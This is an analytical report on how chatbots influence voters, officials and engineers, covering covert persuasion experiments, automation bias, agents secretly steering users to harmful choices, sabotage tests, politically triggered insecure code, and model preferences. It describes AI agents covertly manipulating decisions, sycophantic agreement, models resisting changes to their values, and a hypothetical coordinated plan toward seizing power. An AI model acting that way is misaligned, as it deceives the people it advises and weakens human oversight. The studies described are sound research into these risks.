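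A company could avoid some of the limits of this experiment. Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot a deliberately restrained instruction and didn't train the models to persuade, but a company could train its chatbot to persuade or have it draw on biased sources. Its users might also have trusted the chatbot for years, whereas these participants had used theirs for a month and knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information.

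Other features of the study probably made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers paid people to keep talking, added openings and chose a subject on which people hold their opinions weakly. They expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. A company could instead slant its chatbot to the left or right on everything, but outsiders could discover the bias by asking it the same questions over time.

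### Why one conversation did more than eight weeks

The covert chatbot had less effect than the overt one partly because it had fewer openings to argue its side, which accounts for a factor of about two, but more because its remarks were weaker, which accounts for a factor of about five. The secret instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot's side by about 51 percentage points. If those people had moved as much as people did in the overt conversation, the average effect would have been about half of the overt conversation's 0.36, or 0.18. The actual effect was about a fifth of that.

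In a typical conversation where the covert chatbot raised basic income, it spent only 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the overt conversation, and it did so while people were thinking about something else. The covert effect must also have faded somewhat, because the researchers measured opinions immediately after the overt conversation but often weeks after a covert remark. Among people who had a suitable conversation within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect on those who heard the case was 0.14 standard deviations, about twice the figure for the whole group. That comparison isn't randomised, so it is only suggestive.

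The models themselves could persuade people. In an ordinary survey experiment before the launch, they shifted opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations.

A side experiment on the same platform is closer to the case of the official with the laboratory rules, because the people in it were already discussing the subject and didn't know the answers were slanted. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They secretly instructed it to argue to some participants that social media is good for mental health, and instructed it to be balanced with the rest. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, between the covert and overt results on basic income. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was no longer detectable after about nine.

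The experiments therefore conflict much less than they seem to. A chatbot can influence people considerably by discussing a subject with them at length, but very little by mentioning it in passing. Critics find this difference reassuring, but it is less so when people bring the question to the chatbot themselves.

### The 2026 US midterms

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01 per cent the user asked whom or what to vote for.

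Another analysis, Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, sorted conversations into 189 topics and found that about half a per cent were about politics, close to the share for home furnishing. Only 3 per cent of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. But the share of political conversations rose by about 20 per cent in states with primaries in May, so interest rises when people have something to decide.

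On Election Day, about 10 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). More than 5 per cent were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. Users were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding how to vote in less prominent contests, including judicial races and ballot measures.

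Some users who asked an AI how to vote were given a candidate's name. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter called Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat, who asked Claude how to vote strategically in the mayoral primary to help stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. Bass and Raman both advanced, so the advice probably made no difference to Pratt's defeat. Taylor had also asked for the recommendation, which a covert persuader could not have counted on.

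Measuring this kind of use as a share of conversations can make it look rarer than it is. If someone has 300 conversations in the months before an election and asks how to vote in one of them, that is only a third of one per cent of their conversations, but the answer may decide their vote. These figures are also about Claude, whose users may differ from ChatGPT's much larger audience.

### Average influence and one election

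A company's power over opinion depends on all its users, including those who never discuss politics with its chatbot. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a suitable measure in *Performative Power* (2022), a paper about the power of digital platforms. A firm can choose between various actions, such as changing how it ranks search results or what instructions it gives a chatbot. Each action would change what some users do and leave others as they were. The firm's *performative power* is the largest average change it could cause:

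*P* = the largest value, over all actions *f*, of (1/*N*) × Σ distance(*z*(*u*), *z*(*u*, *f*))

Here *N* is the number of users, *z*(*u*) is what user *u* would do anyway, and *z*(*u*, *f*) is what the same user would do if the firm took action *f*. The sum covers every user, whether or not the action reaches them. If a chatbot moved 2 per cent of its users by 0.36 standard deviations and did not affect the rest, the average change would be only about 0.007 standard deviations.

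The covert effect of 0.034 that Velez and colleagues found is close to the quantity this formula uses, because it averages over everyone given the slanted chatbot. If anything, it understates the power of a firm in that position, because the firm could look for a more effective instruction. Also, if some users moved away from the chatbot's view, they would offset users who moved toward it in the experiment's average, whereas the formula counts changes in either direction.

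The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for a single election:

shift in a candidate's vote = share of voters who consult AI × share of those chats that persuade × effect of a persuasive chat

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who discuss the election with a chatbot | 16% | 24% |
| Chats in which the chatbot argues for the candidate | 2% | 97% |
| Effect of such a chat on vote choice | 1.4 points | 7.2 points |
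| Shift in the candidate's vote | 0.0045 points | 1.7 points |
| Votes gained per million voters | 45 | 17,000 |

The first row uses the survey finding that about half of American adults use chatbots. Participants in the field experiment averaged 64 conversations over the eight weeks, and 0.74 per cent of these were about the midterms, an average of 0.47 per person. So at most 47 per cent of chatbot users discussed the election, or about 24 per cent of adults. Using Anthropic's September figure of 0.51 per cent instead of 0.74 gives 16 per cent of adults. Both estimates are probably too high, since some people will have had several such conversations.

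In the low case, the chatbot argues for a candidate only when someone asks how to vote, as users did in about one in fifty of Claude's election conversations in September. The high case uses the rate at which both GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed an instruction to promote a conspiracy theory. For the effect on vote choice, the low case uses the smallest effect that Lin and colleagues found for a fact-based conversation in the US and Canada, and the high case uses the largest.

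The low case would matter only in a nearly tied race. The high case could decide many national elections, especially since each vote taken from the rival changes the gap between the two candidates by two votes. But the high case requires nearly every chatbot in the country to campaign for the same candidate whenever anyone mentions the election. Users would notice, as they did in the overt conversation about basic income. The effect would also have to last until polling day.

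The ballot estimate from the field experiment provides a check. If a covert chatbot moved its users by 1 point and half of adults used it, the overall shift would be half a point. The uncertainty scales in proportion, giving a range of about −0.8 to 1.9 points, so the experiment is consistent with no effect and with one slightly larger than the high case.

Contests that few people follow are probably more exposed to AI persuasion than a presidential election, for the same reason that obscure policy decisions are. In Massachusetts, Lin and colleagues used conversations with AI to move support for a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs by more than ten points.

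### Powerful listeners, a model's own aims and years of use

The participants in these experiments were voters and online survey-takers, and none had to make a consequential decision. The most that researchers asked of them was a signature or part of a small bonus. It is hard to guess whether an official would be easier or harder to persuade. Costello and colleagues found that people with more education and people who used AI often were somewhat more resistant, but that people who trusted AI moved further in either direction, and a senior official might well fit all three descriptions. Studies of how professionals treat a chatbot's advice are more directly relevant.

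The models in these studies also had no aims of their own. Researchers chose the subject, the side and the listeners, and the models followed instructions. Mowshowitz feared a model that would go wrong only when it had something to gain. Such a model would hardly affect an average over all users, and outsiders who tested it with ordinary questions would probably miss the problem. But it would lack the help that the covert chatbot had. Velez and colleagues used software to refine that chatbot's instruction on real messages from participants, whereas a chat-only model ordinarily receives no information about what a user did after the conversation.

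No experiment has lasted longer than a few months, although some people will talk to chatbots for decades. Velez and colleagues saw no clear sign that the covert effect was growing from week to week, and they cancelled a later survey because the effect was so small. The effect over years depends heavily on how changes in opinion fade. Suppose that a chatbot gives the same push every month and that 40 per cent of the effect survives each month, roughly as in the 2025 experiments. The combined effect would never exceed about 1.7 times that of one push. But Hackenburg and colleagues still found about 14 per cent of the effect after ten months, when that rate of fading would have left almost nothing. If that remainder were permanent, five years of monthly pushes would add up to more than eight times the effect of one. Both estimates assume that every push works equally well, which is doubtful,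 since the people who heard more about basic income moved no further than those who heard less.

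## How far officials and engineers act on what chatbots tell them

Advice differs from persuasion because the user asks the question and wants an answer. Often the user can't check that answer, as with the official and the laboratory rules. The political experiments measured how far a conversation changed people's opinions. For advice, the more important measure is how often people follow it, and above all how often they follow it when it is wrong.

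Following a good adviser is usually sensible, but researchers distinguish two mistakes people make with advice from machines. *Automation bias* means relying on a machine more than its record justifies, or following it against better evidence. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. A missing warning is easy to overlook with a chatbot. If the official asks only which policy costs less, and the answer leaves out past leaks, the official may never think of them. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to think it better than one's own judgement.

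Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile systems misidentified aircraft and three people were killed. Military practice was to default to the automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this and trusted their own judgement.

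### What officials have asked chatbots

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper in August 2025 that he often used AI "for a second opinion". *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) reports that he asked what others had done and whether his government should "think the complete opposite". He said other cabinet members also used AI in their daily work. UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT* reports that, after the remark drew criticism, his spokesperson said he didn't share sensitive information with the chatbots. A chatbot can still sway a decision without that information.

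The fullest public record of a minister's questions to a chatbot is *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology released after a freedom of information request. Kyle, who then led the department, asked which podcasts he should appear on and which of them had the most listeners. He also asked for explanations of antimatter, "quantum" and digital inclusion. His only real policy question was why small and medium-sized businesses were so slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT gave ten reasons without citing any sources, then suggested remedies he hadn't asked for, including government grants and subsidies. Because Kyle was the minister responsible, this came close to policy advice, though nothing in the record shows that he acted on it.

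Kyle's colleagues are harder to assess. DSIT stated that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity. But when a request about four of them also covered other generative AI systems, DSIT (2025) confirmed that it held relevant information and withheld it. The two replies are consistent if some of those ministers had used another company's chatbot.

Major General William "Hank" Taylor, then acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters in October 2025 that "Chat and I are really close lately". DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads* reports that his staff regularly used AI to predict supply needs and that he was interested in using it for weekly reports and intelligence. He was also working with his soldiers on how they make individual decisions, including personal ones that affect the force's readiness. The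 Blaze's *US Army says it is not replacing 'human decision-making' with AI* reports the Army's response to the resulting coverage.

All of this is research, drafting or brainstorming, and none of it shows a chatbot settling a question of war or policy. But research also shapes decisions. When Kristersson asks what other countries have done, the chatbot chooses which countries to mention. If it lists only those where self-certification went well, its answer favors self-certification even though it doesn't explicitly recommend it.

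Many officials in less senior posts also use chatbots. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries. Sixty-eight per cent had used generative AI at work. Of those, more than 70 per cent had written emails with it, and more than half had used it to read, review or edit documents. The participants came from an online panel and a third of them worked in education, so we can learn little from the survey about senior policymakers. But 77 per cent of supervisors had used generative AI, compared with 62 per cent of other staff.

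In the EU, 65 per cent of respondents had used generative AI at work, but only 19 per cent said their organisation had adopted AI. Anthropic counts governments' caution about new technology as a protection against slanted advice, but these figures suggest that a ministry can be very cautious about buying a chatbot while most of its staff already use one. More than half of all respondents also said they had too little guidance on using AI.

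Official programmes have since made chatbots easier to access. OpenAI announced that it would make ChatGPT available across the US government (Min, 2025, *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*). With an official programme, a ministry can at least keep records and train staff, which it can't do for chatbots it doesn't know its staff are using.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

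In the largest experiment on AI advice in security decisions, Horowitz and Kahn showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of military aircraft and gave them seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own side. An AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs.

People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. Those with middling knowledge and experience of AI did so 25 per cent of the time, and those with the most did so 16 per cent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about a technology become overconfident about it, then learn its limits as they find out more. An official who uses a chatbot every day but has never learned how it goes wrong may change their answers nearly as often as the middle group. However, these figures count all changes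 of mind, including sensible ones.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment, using the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice themselves. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, whether human or AI, was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to civilians.

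Cadets and civilians alike failed to follow a correct recommendation in about 45 per cent of trials with AI advice. This figure includes people who were confident in their first answer, so distrust of the AI doesn't explain all of it. Still, it counts against the idea that people do whatever a machine suggests.

The cadets' results are encouraging, but the task had safeguards that a chatbot conversation wouldn't have. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and they could compare the picture with a guide. The laboratory official asked the chatbot before forming a view and had no guide to compare the answer with. The cadets were also students, and the civilians had done the task three years earlier, before ChatGPT came out.

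A better adviser can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with a consistently very accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and an official catches eight of them and acts on the other two. If the chatbot improves to two wrong answers in 100 and the official therefore stops checking, the official still acts on two wrong answers. Unintentional errors do no more damage than before, but the official would now also miss any deliberate slant.

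People may also stop noticing that they don't know something. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions chosen so that the AI's advice would be wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but with AI available they almost never did, even when the advice appeared without their asking for it. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. Paying for accuracy and penalising mistakes helped, but participants with AI still declined far less often than those without it.

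These were deliberate trick questions, so they don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. But officials often call a virologist because they don't have an answer. A chatbot that always gives them one may do harm by preventing that call, even if it doesn't change anything they already believe.

Experiments with working policymakers are scarce. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a field experiment in which results varied by task, both in extracting information from complex documents and in analysing data. It advises workers not to use the output verbatim. Other studies test the models without officials. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) examines how six models reason about real bills in the Romanian parliament, and whether invented content is a bigger problem there than ideological bias. *Social Policy of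 Large Language Models* (2026) has four models divide a hypothetical social budget for Spain and Germany among twelve areas of spending. Such tests can reveal bias in the advice, but they don't show whether officials would follow it.

### Following advice without changing course

Most people say they follow a chatbot's personal advice. In a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75 per cent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. People reported following advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice, and more than 60 per cent reported following it even when the stakes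 were high.

These figures are less alarming than they look. In the control group, 59.5 per cent also reported following the chatbot's advice, so discussing a personal problem added only about 16 percentage points. All the figures are self-reported. Much of the advice probably matched what people already intended to do, or what any sensible friend would have suggested.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied a decision about real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant and some didn't discuss it. Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But they pledged an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT,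 £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without a discussion, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of a few pounds.

The chatbot had little effect partly because it mostly agreed with people. It affirmed the participant's plan in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. The preference the model showed when questioned directly also largely disappeared in conversation. When the researchers asked it how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, but when it suggested an amount to a participant, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' average.

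AI models often side with the user. Stanford University (2026) describes a study in which models asked for advice on personal dilemmas endorsed the user's position 49 per cent more often than humans did. According to Fortune (2026), researchers worry that doctors might use such a model to confirm their first guess at a diagnosis instead of looking further.

An agreeable chatbot can't push its own policy very hard, since it tends to support whatever the official already prefers. But it also gives a poor second opinion, because it fails to object when the official is wrong. This is why Kristersson's habit of asking whether to do the complete opposite is sensible. The chatbot's influence should be greatest when the user has no preference for it to agree with, and people often ask for advice because they haven't made up their minds.

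*Tailored to you* (2026), though, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons. This tendency protects people against poorly argued advice, but less against a model that can give good reasons for either policy.

### An adviser with a hidden aim

Unlike these studies of personal advice, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents that had been told to mislead people. In the experiment, 233 participants considered invented situations involving purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They discussed the options with an agent that either tried to help them or secretly tried to steer them towards a harmful choice.

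In the financial situations, about 60 per cent of people who talked to a steering agent moved towards a harmful option, compared with 28 or 36 per cent of those who talked to the helpful agent (the paper gives both figures). In the personal conflicts, it was about 42 per cent with a steering agent and 13 per cent with the helpful one. At least three-quarters of the people who talked to a steering agent called it helpful. Suspicion was most common in the financial situations, but even there fewer than a third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

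These effects are far larger than those of the passing remarks Velez and colleagues tested, probably because Sabour's agents slanted the answer to the question the person was asking. Much of the harm also arose because people did not get good advice. In the financial situations, people switched to the best option 32 per cent of the time with the helpful agent, but only about 5 per cent of the time with the steering agents.

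The choices were hypothetical, and people may well think harder before spending their own money. As in the political experiments, the researchers set the agents' aims.

Anthropic ran an experiment closer to office work in 2024, as part of a set of tests for sabotage by its Claude 3 models. Participants made fictional business decisions based on more documents than they could absorb without an AI's help, while the model tried to steer them towards a particular choice. When it pushed harder, more people chose wrongly, but participants also became more suspicious. Those models are now very old, and newer ones can probably steer people more subtly. The set-up still resembles a minister's position more closely than the other experiments do, because someone with too much to read relies on a summary and can't tell what it leaves out.

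### Code that works and isn't safe

Engineers can run the code a chatbot gives them and see whether it crashes, which gives them an advantage over officials, who can't test a policy memo that way. But code that works perfectly for its users can still let an intruder in.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) shows how security flaws in AI-written code can vary with details irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The company's researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". They sent every combination to the model five times, 30,250 requests in all, and had another AI grade the security of the answers.

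When the description contained no politically sensitive words, 19 per cent of the code had security flaws. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share with severe flaws rose to 27.2 per cent. Mentions of Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also made the code less secure. In one test the model built a working website for a Uyghur community but left out any real check on who was logged in, so anybody could open the administrators' page. A request for a football fan club's website produced much milder flaws.

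This bias is systematic, but the results can be explained without assuming that the model has a goal. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line may have taught it to associate certain words with bad things, and that this association affected the code it wrote. The flaws fit this explanation. Some of the code for the Tibetan bank was invalid and would have failed as soon as somebody ran it, whereas a saboteur would want the program to run and the weakness to stay hidden. The flaws also didn't favour anyone in particular, because any criminal could exploit an open administrators' page as easily as the Chinese government could.

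The Uyghur group's website is equally open to intruders whether the model has a goal or only a learned association, but the difference helps predict what the model will do next. A model with a goal would look for other ways to harm the same customers if one failed, and might behave well during a test. A model with only a learned association would do neither, so testers can find the association by changing one word at a time, as CrowdStrike did.

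It is less clear how often engineers catch such flaws. CrowdStrike cites a survey in which up to 90 per cent of developers used AI coding tools in 2025, but developers who use these tools may still check the output. Horowitz and Kahn mention that Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers written by ChatGPT because so many contained subtle errors. The people who posted them clearly hadn't checked enough, though they were volunteering help to strangers and may take more care with their employers' software. Yet the natural check is to see whether the program does what the customer wanted, and the Uyghur website would have passed that check despite its flaws.

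### When the checks share an adviser

Other people usually check a slanted answer before it becomes a law or part of a power station's software. An official has staff and colleagues, an engineer has code reviewers, and a court can sometimes overturn the result. These people give less protection if they would make the same mistake.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three people review the laboratory rules and each has a 1 in 10 chance of missing a serious problem. If they work independently, all three will miss it 1 time in 1,000. Now suppose that in one case out of ten they are all busy, so each asks the chatbot that helped to write the draft whether it is sound, and each accepts its assurance that it is. All three then miss the problem every time in those cases. The overall chance of missing it becomes

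0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009

or about 1 in 10. The reviewers do their job properly nine times out of ten, and the protection is still a hundred times weaker.

The officials described earlier may have consulted the same chatbot as their own staff. Kristersson used a chatbot for second opinions and said that other ministers used AI too. If his advisers had drafted a proposal with ChatGPT, his second opinion might have repeated the advice already in it. According to a commentary in the Small Wars Journal (2026) arguing that AI can't replace a commander's staff, Taylor used the chatbot for personal decisions and encouraged his subordinates to do the same. A staff officer is less useful as a check on the general if both have just read the same answer.

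Code review has the same weakness, because a reviewer who asks the model that wrote a program whether it is secure may get a confident yes even if it isn't. In CrowdStrike's test, DeepSeek-R1 stated that its flawed code for the Tibetan bank followed "PayPal's best practices". An automatic scanner built on different principles would be a better check, because it wouldn't share the model's associations. CrowdStrike also advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it, since general benchmarks won't contain the words that lead it to write flawed code.

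Dependence on one model can also spread a mistake between institutions. Countries often learn from each other's failures, and a country that keeps inspections can show others what they lost by dropping theirs. If officials in ten countries consult the same model about laboratory rules, any bias in its advice reaches all ten, and there may be no unaffected country to compare them with. In 2023, 63 per cent of UK public sector users of generative AI named ChatGPT and 5 per cent named the next most popular system. The market has since become somewhat more varied, and by 2025 Esnaashari and colleagues found Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini in wide use as well. But Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so a ministry that checks Copilot against ChatGPT may be comparing answers from much the same model.

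Courts are less likely to share the officials' mistake, but they act late and only when somebody brings a case, as the refused loan applicant did over SCHUFA's credit score. When a government relaxes its laboratory rules, there may be nobody like that applicant to bring a case. Courts also tend to check whether an official followed the law and gave adequate reasons, which a chatbot is very good at supplying.

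*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a set of guidelines for policymaking, recommends that policymakers check a model's claims against original sources and that a named person answer for each decision. Checking sources catches invented facts but may miss a one-sided selection of true ones. Holding a named person responsible should make that person more careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias seems to depend partly on accountability, and penalties for mistakes helped in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues.

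The guidelines also recommend that institutions preserve their ability to work without the model. This is probably the most useful advice against shared mistakes, and not everyone on staff has to follow it. If one of the three reviewers always reads the laboratory rules without consulting a chatbot, the chance that all three miss the problem falls from about 1 in 10 to about 1 in 90. That reviewer will be slower than the others, so a busy ministry will be tempted to do without such a reviewer.

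## How consistent an AI's goals must be for its advice to add up

A reviewer who never consults the chatbot helps protect one set of laboratory rules. But the same model may also advise virologists, journalists and voters, and its answers could push them all in the same direction. How much harm that would do depends on the model's goal coherence, of which three degrees matter here.

With a *systematic bias*, the chatbot tends to favour self-certification, whoever asks. With a *common aim*, it works towards laxer rules, using a different method for each user. It tells the official that inspections cost too much, helps a journalist research a bungled inspection, and changes the subject with a virologist who likes inspections. With a *coordinated plan*, different conversations do different jobs in a set order. Some discredit the inspectorate, then others help a sympathetic person to become its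 head, and nobody proposes abolishing it until that person is in charge.

| | What it could cause | What the copies of the model need |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic bias | Slow drift in opinion, and the same mistake in many decisions | Shared weights or shared instructions |
| Common aim | Faster drift, and extra pressure on users who have influence | The same, plus enough knowledge of each listener to choose an approach |
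| Coordinated plan | A chain of events that no single conversation could cause, such as a seizure of power | All of this, plus memory or communication, so that each copy knows which steps are done |

A model's *weights* are the numbers it acquires in training. Every copy has the same weights, so copies can slant their advice in the same direction from the start without communicating, just as two calculators with the same fault give the same wrong answer. A political party, by contrast, has to recruit people and tell them what to say before they all promote the same goals.

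### What adds up and what cancels

If *N* conversations each nudge something by an amount *e* in the same direction, the total is *N* × *e*. If each nudge is equally likely to go either way, most of them cancel. The total is rarely exactly zero, for the same reason that a thousand coin tosses rarely give exactly 500 heads. Each random nudge adds *e*² to the variance of the total, and the typical size of the total is the square root of that variance:

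same direction: *N* × *e*

random directions: √(*N* × *e*²) = *e* × √*N*

Over *N* conversations, nudges in the same direction add up to about √*N* times as much as nudges in random directions, which is 1,000 times as much for a million conversations. Suppose each conversation raises or lowers the chance that somebody votes for a candidate by a tenth of a percentage point. A million conversations would gain the candidate about 1,000 votes if they all raised that chance, but would gain or lose only about one vote if the direction were random.

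A chatbot that often contradicts itself can still push the public in one direction, because even a slight bias outweighs chance over enough conversations. If it favours one side in 50.1 per cent of a million conversations and the other side in 49.9 per cent, the favoured side gets 2,000 more nudges, while chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 1,000. Over a billion conversations, the same bias produces a gap of two million, compared with about 32,000 from chance.

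But a slight bias won't move opinions much. With a split of 50.1 to 49.9, the average user moves by only a five-hundredth of *e*, and *e* may itself be small. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of passing remarks moved opinions by about a thirtieth of a standard deviation. An election depends on the average shift per voter, and once the chatbot talks to everyone, it can't raise that average by reaching more people. Large numbers make a slight bias easier to tell apart from chance, but that doesn't help a candidate win.

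If a chatbot consistently strengthens whatever view each user already holds, its effects cancel across an evenly divided public, so people move further apart but the average view stays the same. The biases of rival companies' models can also cancel out. If ten equally popular models had unrelated biases of the same size, their combined effect would typically be about a third as large as if they all leaned the same way.

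### Why drift is not a plan

Adding up nudges is a reasonable way to think about votes and attitudes, but a poor way to think about most scenarios in which an AI causes a catastrophe, because those involve steps that must happen in order. For example, someone has to be appointed to a post before they can misuse it, and making a million people feel slightly warmer towards self-certification doesn't get anyone appointed.

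A plan with ten steps, each with an even chance of working, succeeds about 1 time in 1,000 if every step gets one try. If the planner notices failures and can try each step up to three times, each step works seven times out of eight, and the whole plan succeeds about 1 time in 4. A chat-only model is badly placed to notice failures and try again, because it usually never learns whether a step worked, such as whether an official signed new rules.

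Copies of the model that share an aim and can search the web could partly make up for this by reading the news. A copy that reads that the government has dropped inspections could start encouraging laboratories to take on riskier work, without any message from the copy that advised the official. From outside, this would look like coordination. It would work only for steps that become public, and only if the plan is simple enough for each copy to work out on its own.

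Drift can still contribute to a catastrophe. If the public became indifferent to laboratory safety, for example, there might be fewer inspectors to notice a leak. But something else would have to cause the leak, and a bias in a chatbot's answers gives no control over when that happens or who benefits.

### Preferences in forced choices

Whether chatbots lean consistently is a question that researchers can test. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, many times over, and then looked for a set of numbers that would explain the choices. Each outcome *x* got an average value μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), and the chance of choosing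 *x* over *y* was

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two values into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50 per cent, and a gap equal to the combined spread gives about 84 per cent. If a model answered at random or kept contradicting itself, no set of values and spreads would predict its choices well.

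Mazeika and colleagues found that utility functions predicted the preferences of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three options produced circular preferences, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. More capable models also had more similar preferences, which the researchers suspect comes from overlapping training text. Most models' preferences on 150 proposals for American policy clustered together on the left, which makes it less likely that rival companies' biases will cancel out.

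Larger models were more opposed to outcomes that would give an AI power by force, but they moderately liked other kinds of power. They were also less willing to have their own values changed.

Critics mostly attacked the claim that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which was inferred from the model's choices between lettered options. One critic reran part of the experiment with a wording that made it explicit that the people in the other option would die, and the preferences for some nationalities and religions became much weaker. GPT-4o-mini seemed to have read the original question as asking which piece of news it would rather hear. One of the paper's authors replied that the rankings held up under several phrasings, but agreed that the models have no single set of values for all situations. The author added that letting the models reason first brought the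 exchange rates much closer to equal.

 

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, had models divide money between themselves and someone else. Most split it equally, but changing the framing of the prompt reliably made them keep more. A model's preferences can be very consistent within one kind of question and still be little help in predicting what it will do in another.

### Preferences in advice

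Several groups have since tested whether models' advice to users reflects such preferences. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), five models first ranked 72 entities that a user might donate to. In separate conversations, a user then asked which of two entities to support. The models' recommendations closely matched their own rankings, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match). When a user asked how to divide $100,000, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

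A close match between a model's rankings and its recommendations is less alarming than it sounds, because an honest adviser would also recommend the charity it thinks is better. The models also often refused to answer, so the researchers pressed them. But each model refused more often for the entities it ranked lower.

The same preferences had little effect on how well the models worked. Slama and colleagues gave them reading questions and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear pattern. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) told seven models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. In 51.2 per cent of cases, blind judges favoured the text written for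 an outcome the model ranked highly, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task.

Models' preferences seem to affect what they recommend much more than how hard they work. This is more reassuring for a company whose agents write code than for a ministry that uses a chat-only system to get recommendations.

The most direct test of advice is by Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*. They took 220 questions without a correct answer, on subjects from student debt to software design, and made six models pick a side. In fresh conversations, a user then leaned towards one side or the other and asked for help. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, and the researchers set the signs so that plus meant the side the tested model had picked. If *s*₁ is the score when the user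 leans towards the model's side and *s*₂ the score when the user leans away from it, then

own influence = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / 2

user's influence = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / 2

A model that always agrees with the user scores +4 and −4, so its own influence is zero. A model that always pushes its own side scores +4 both times, so the user's influence is zero. Across an evenly divided public, the users' influence cancels out, so only the model's own influence adds up.

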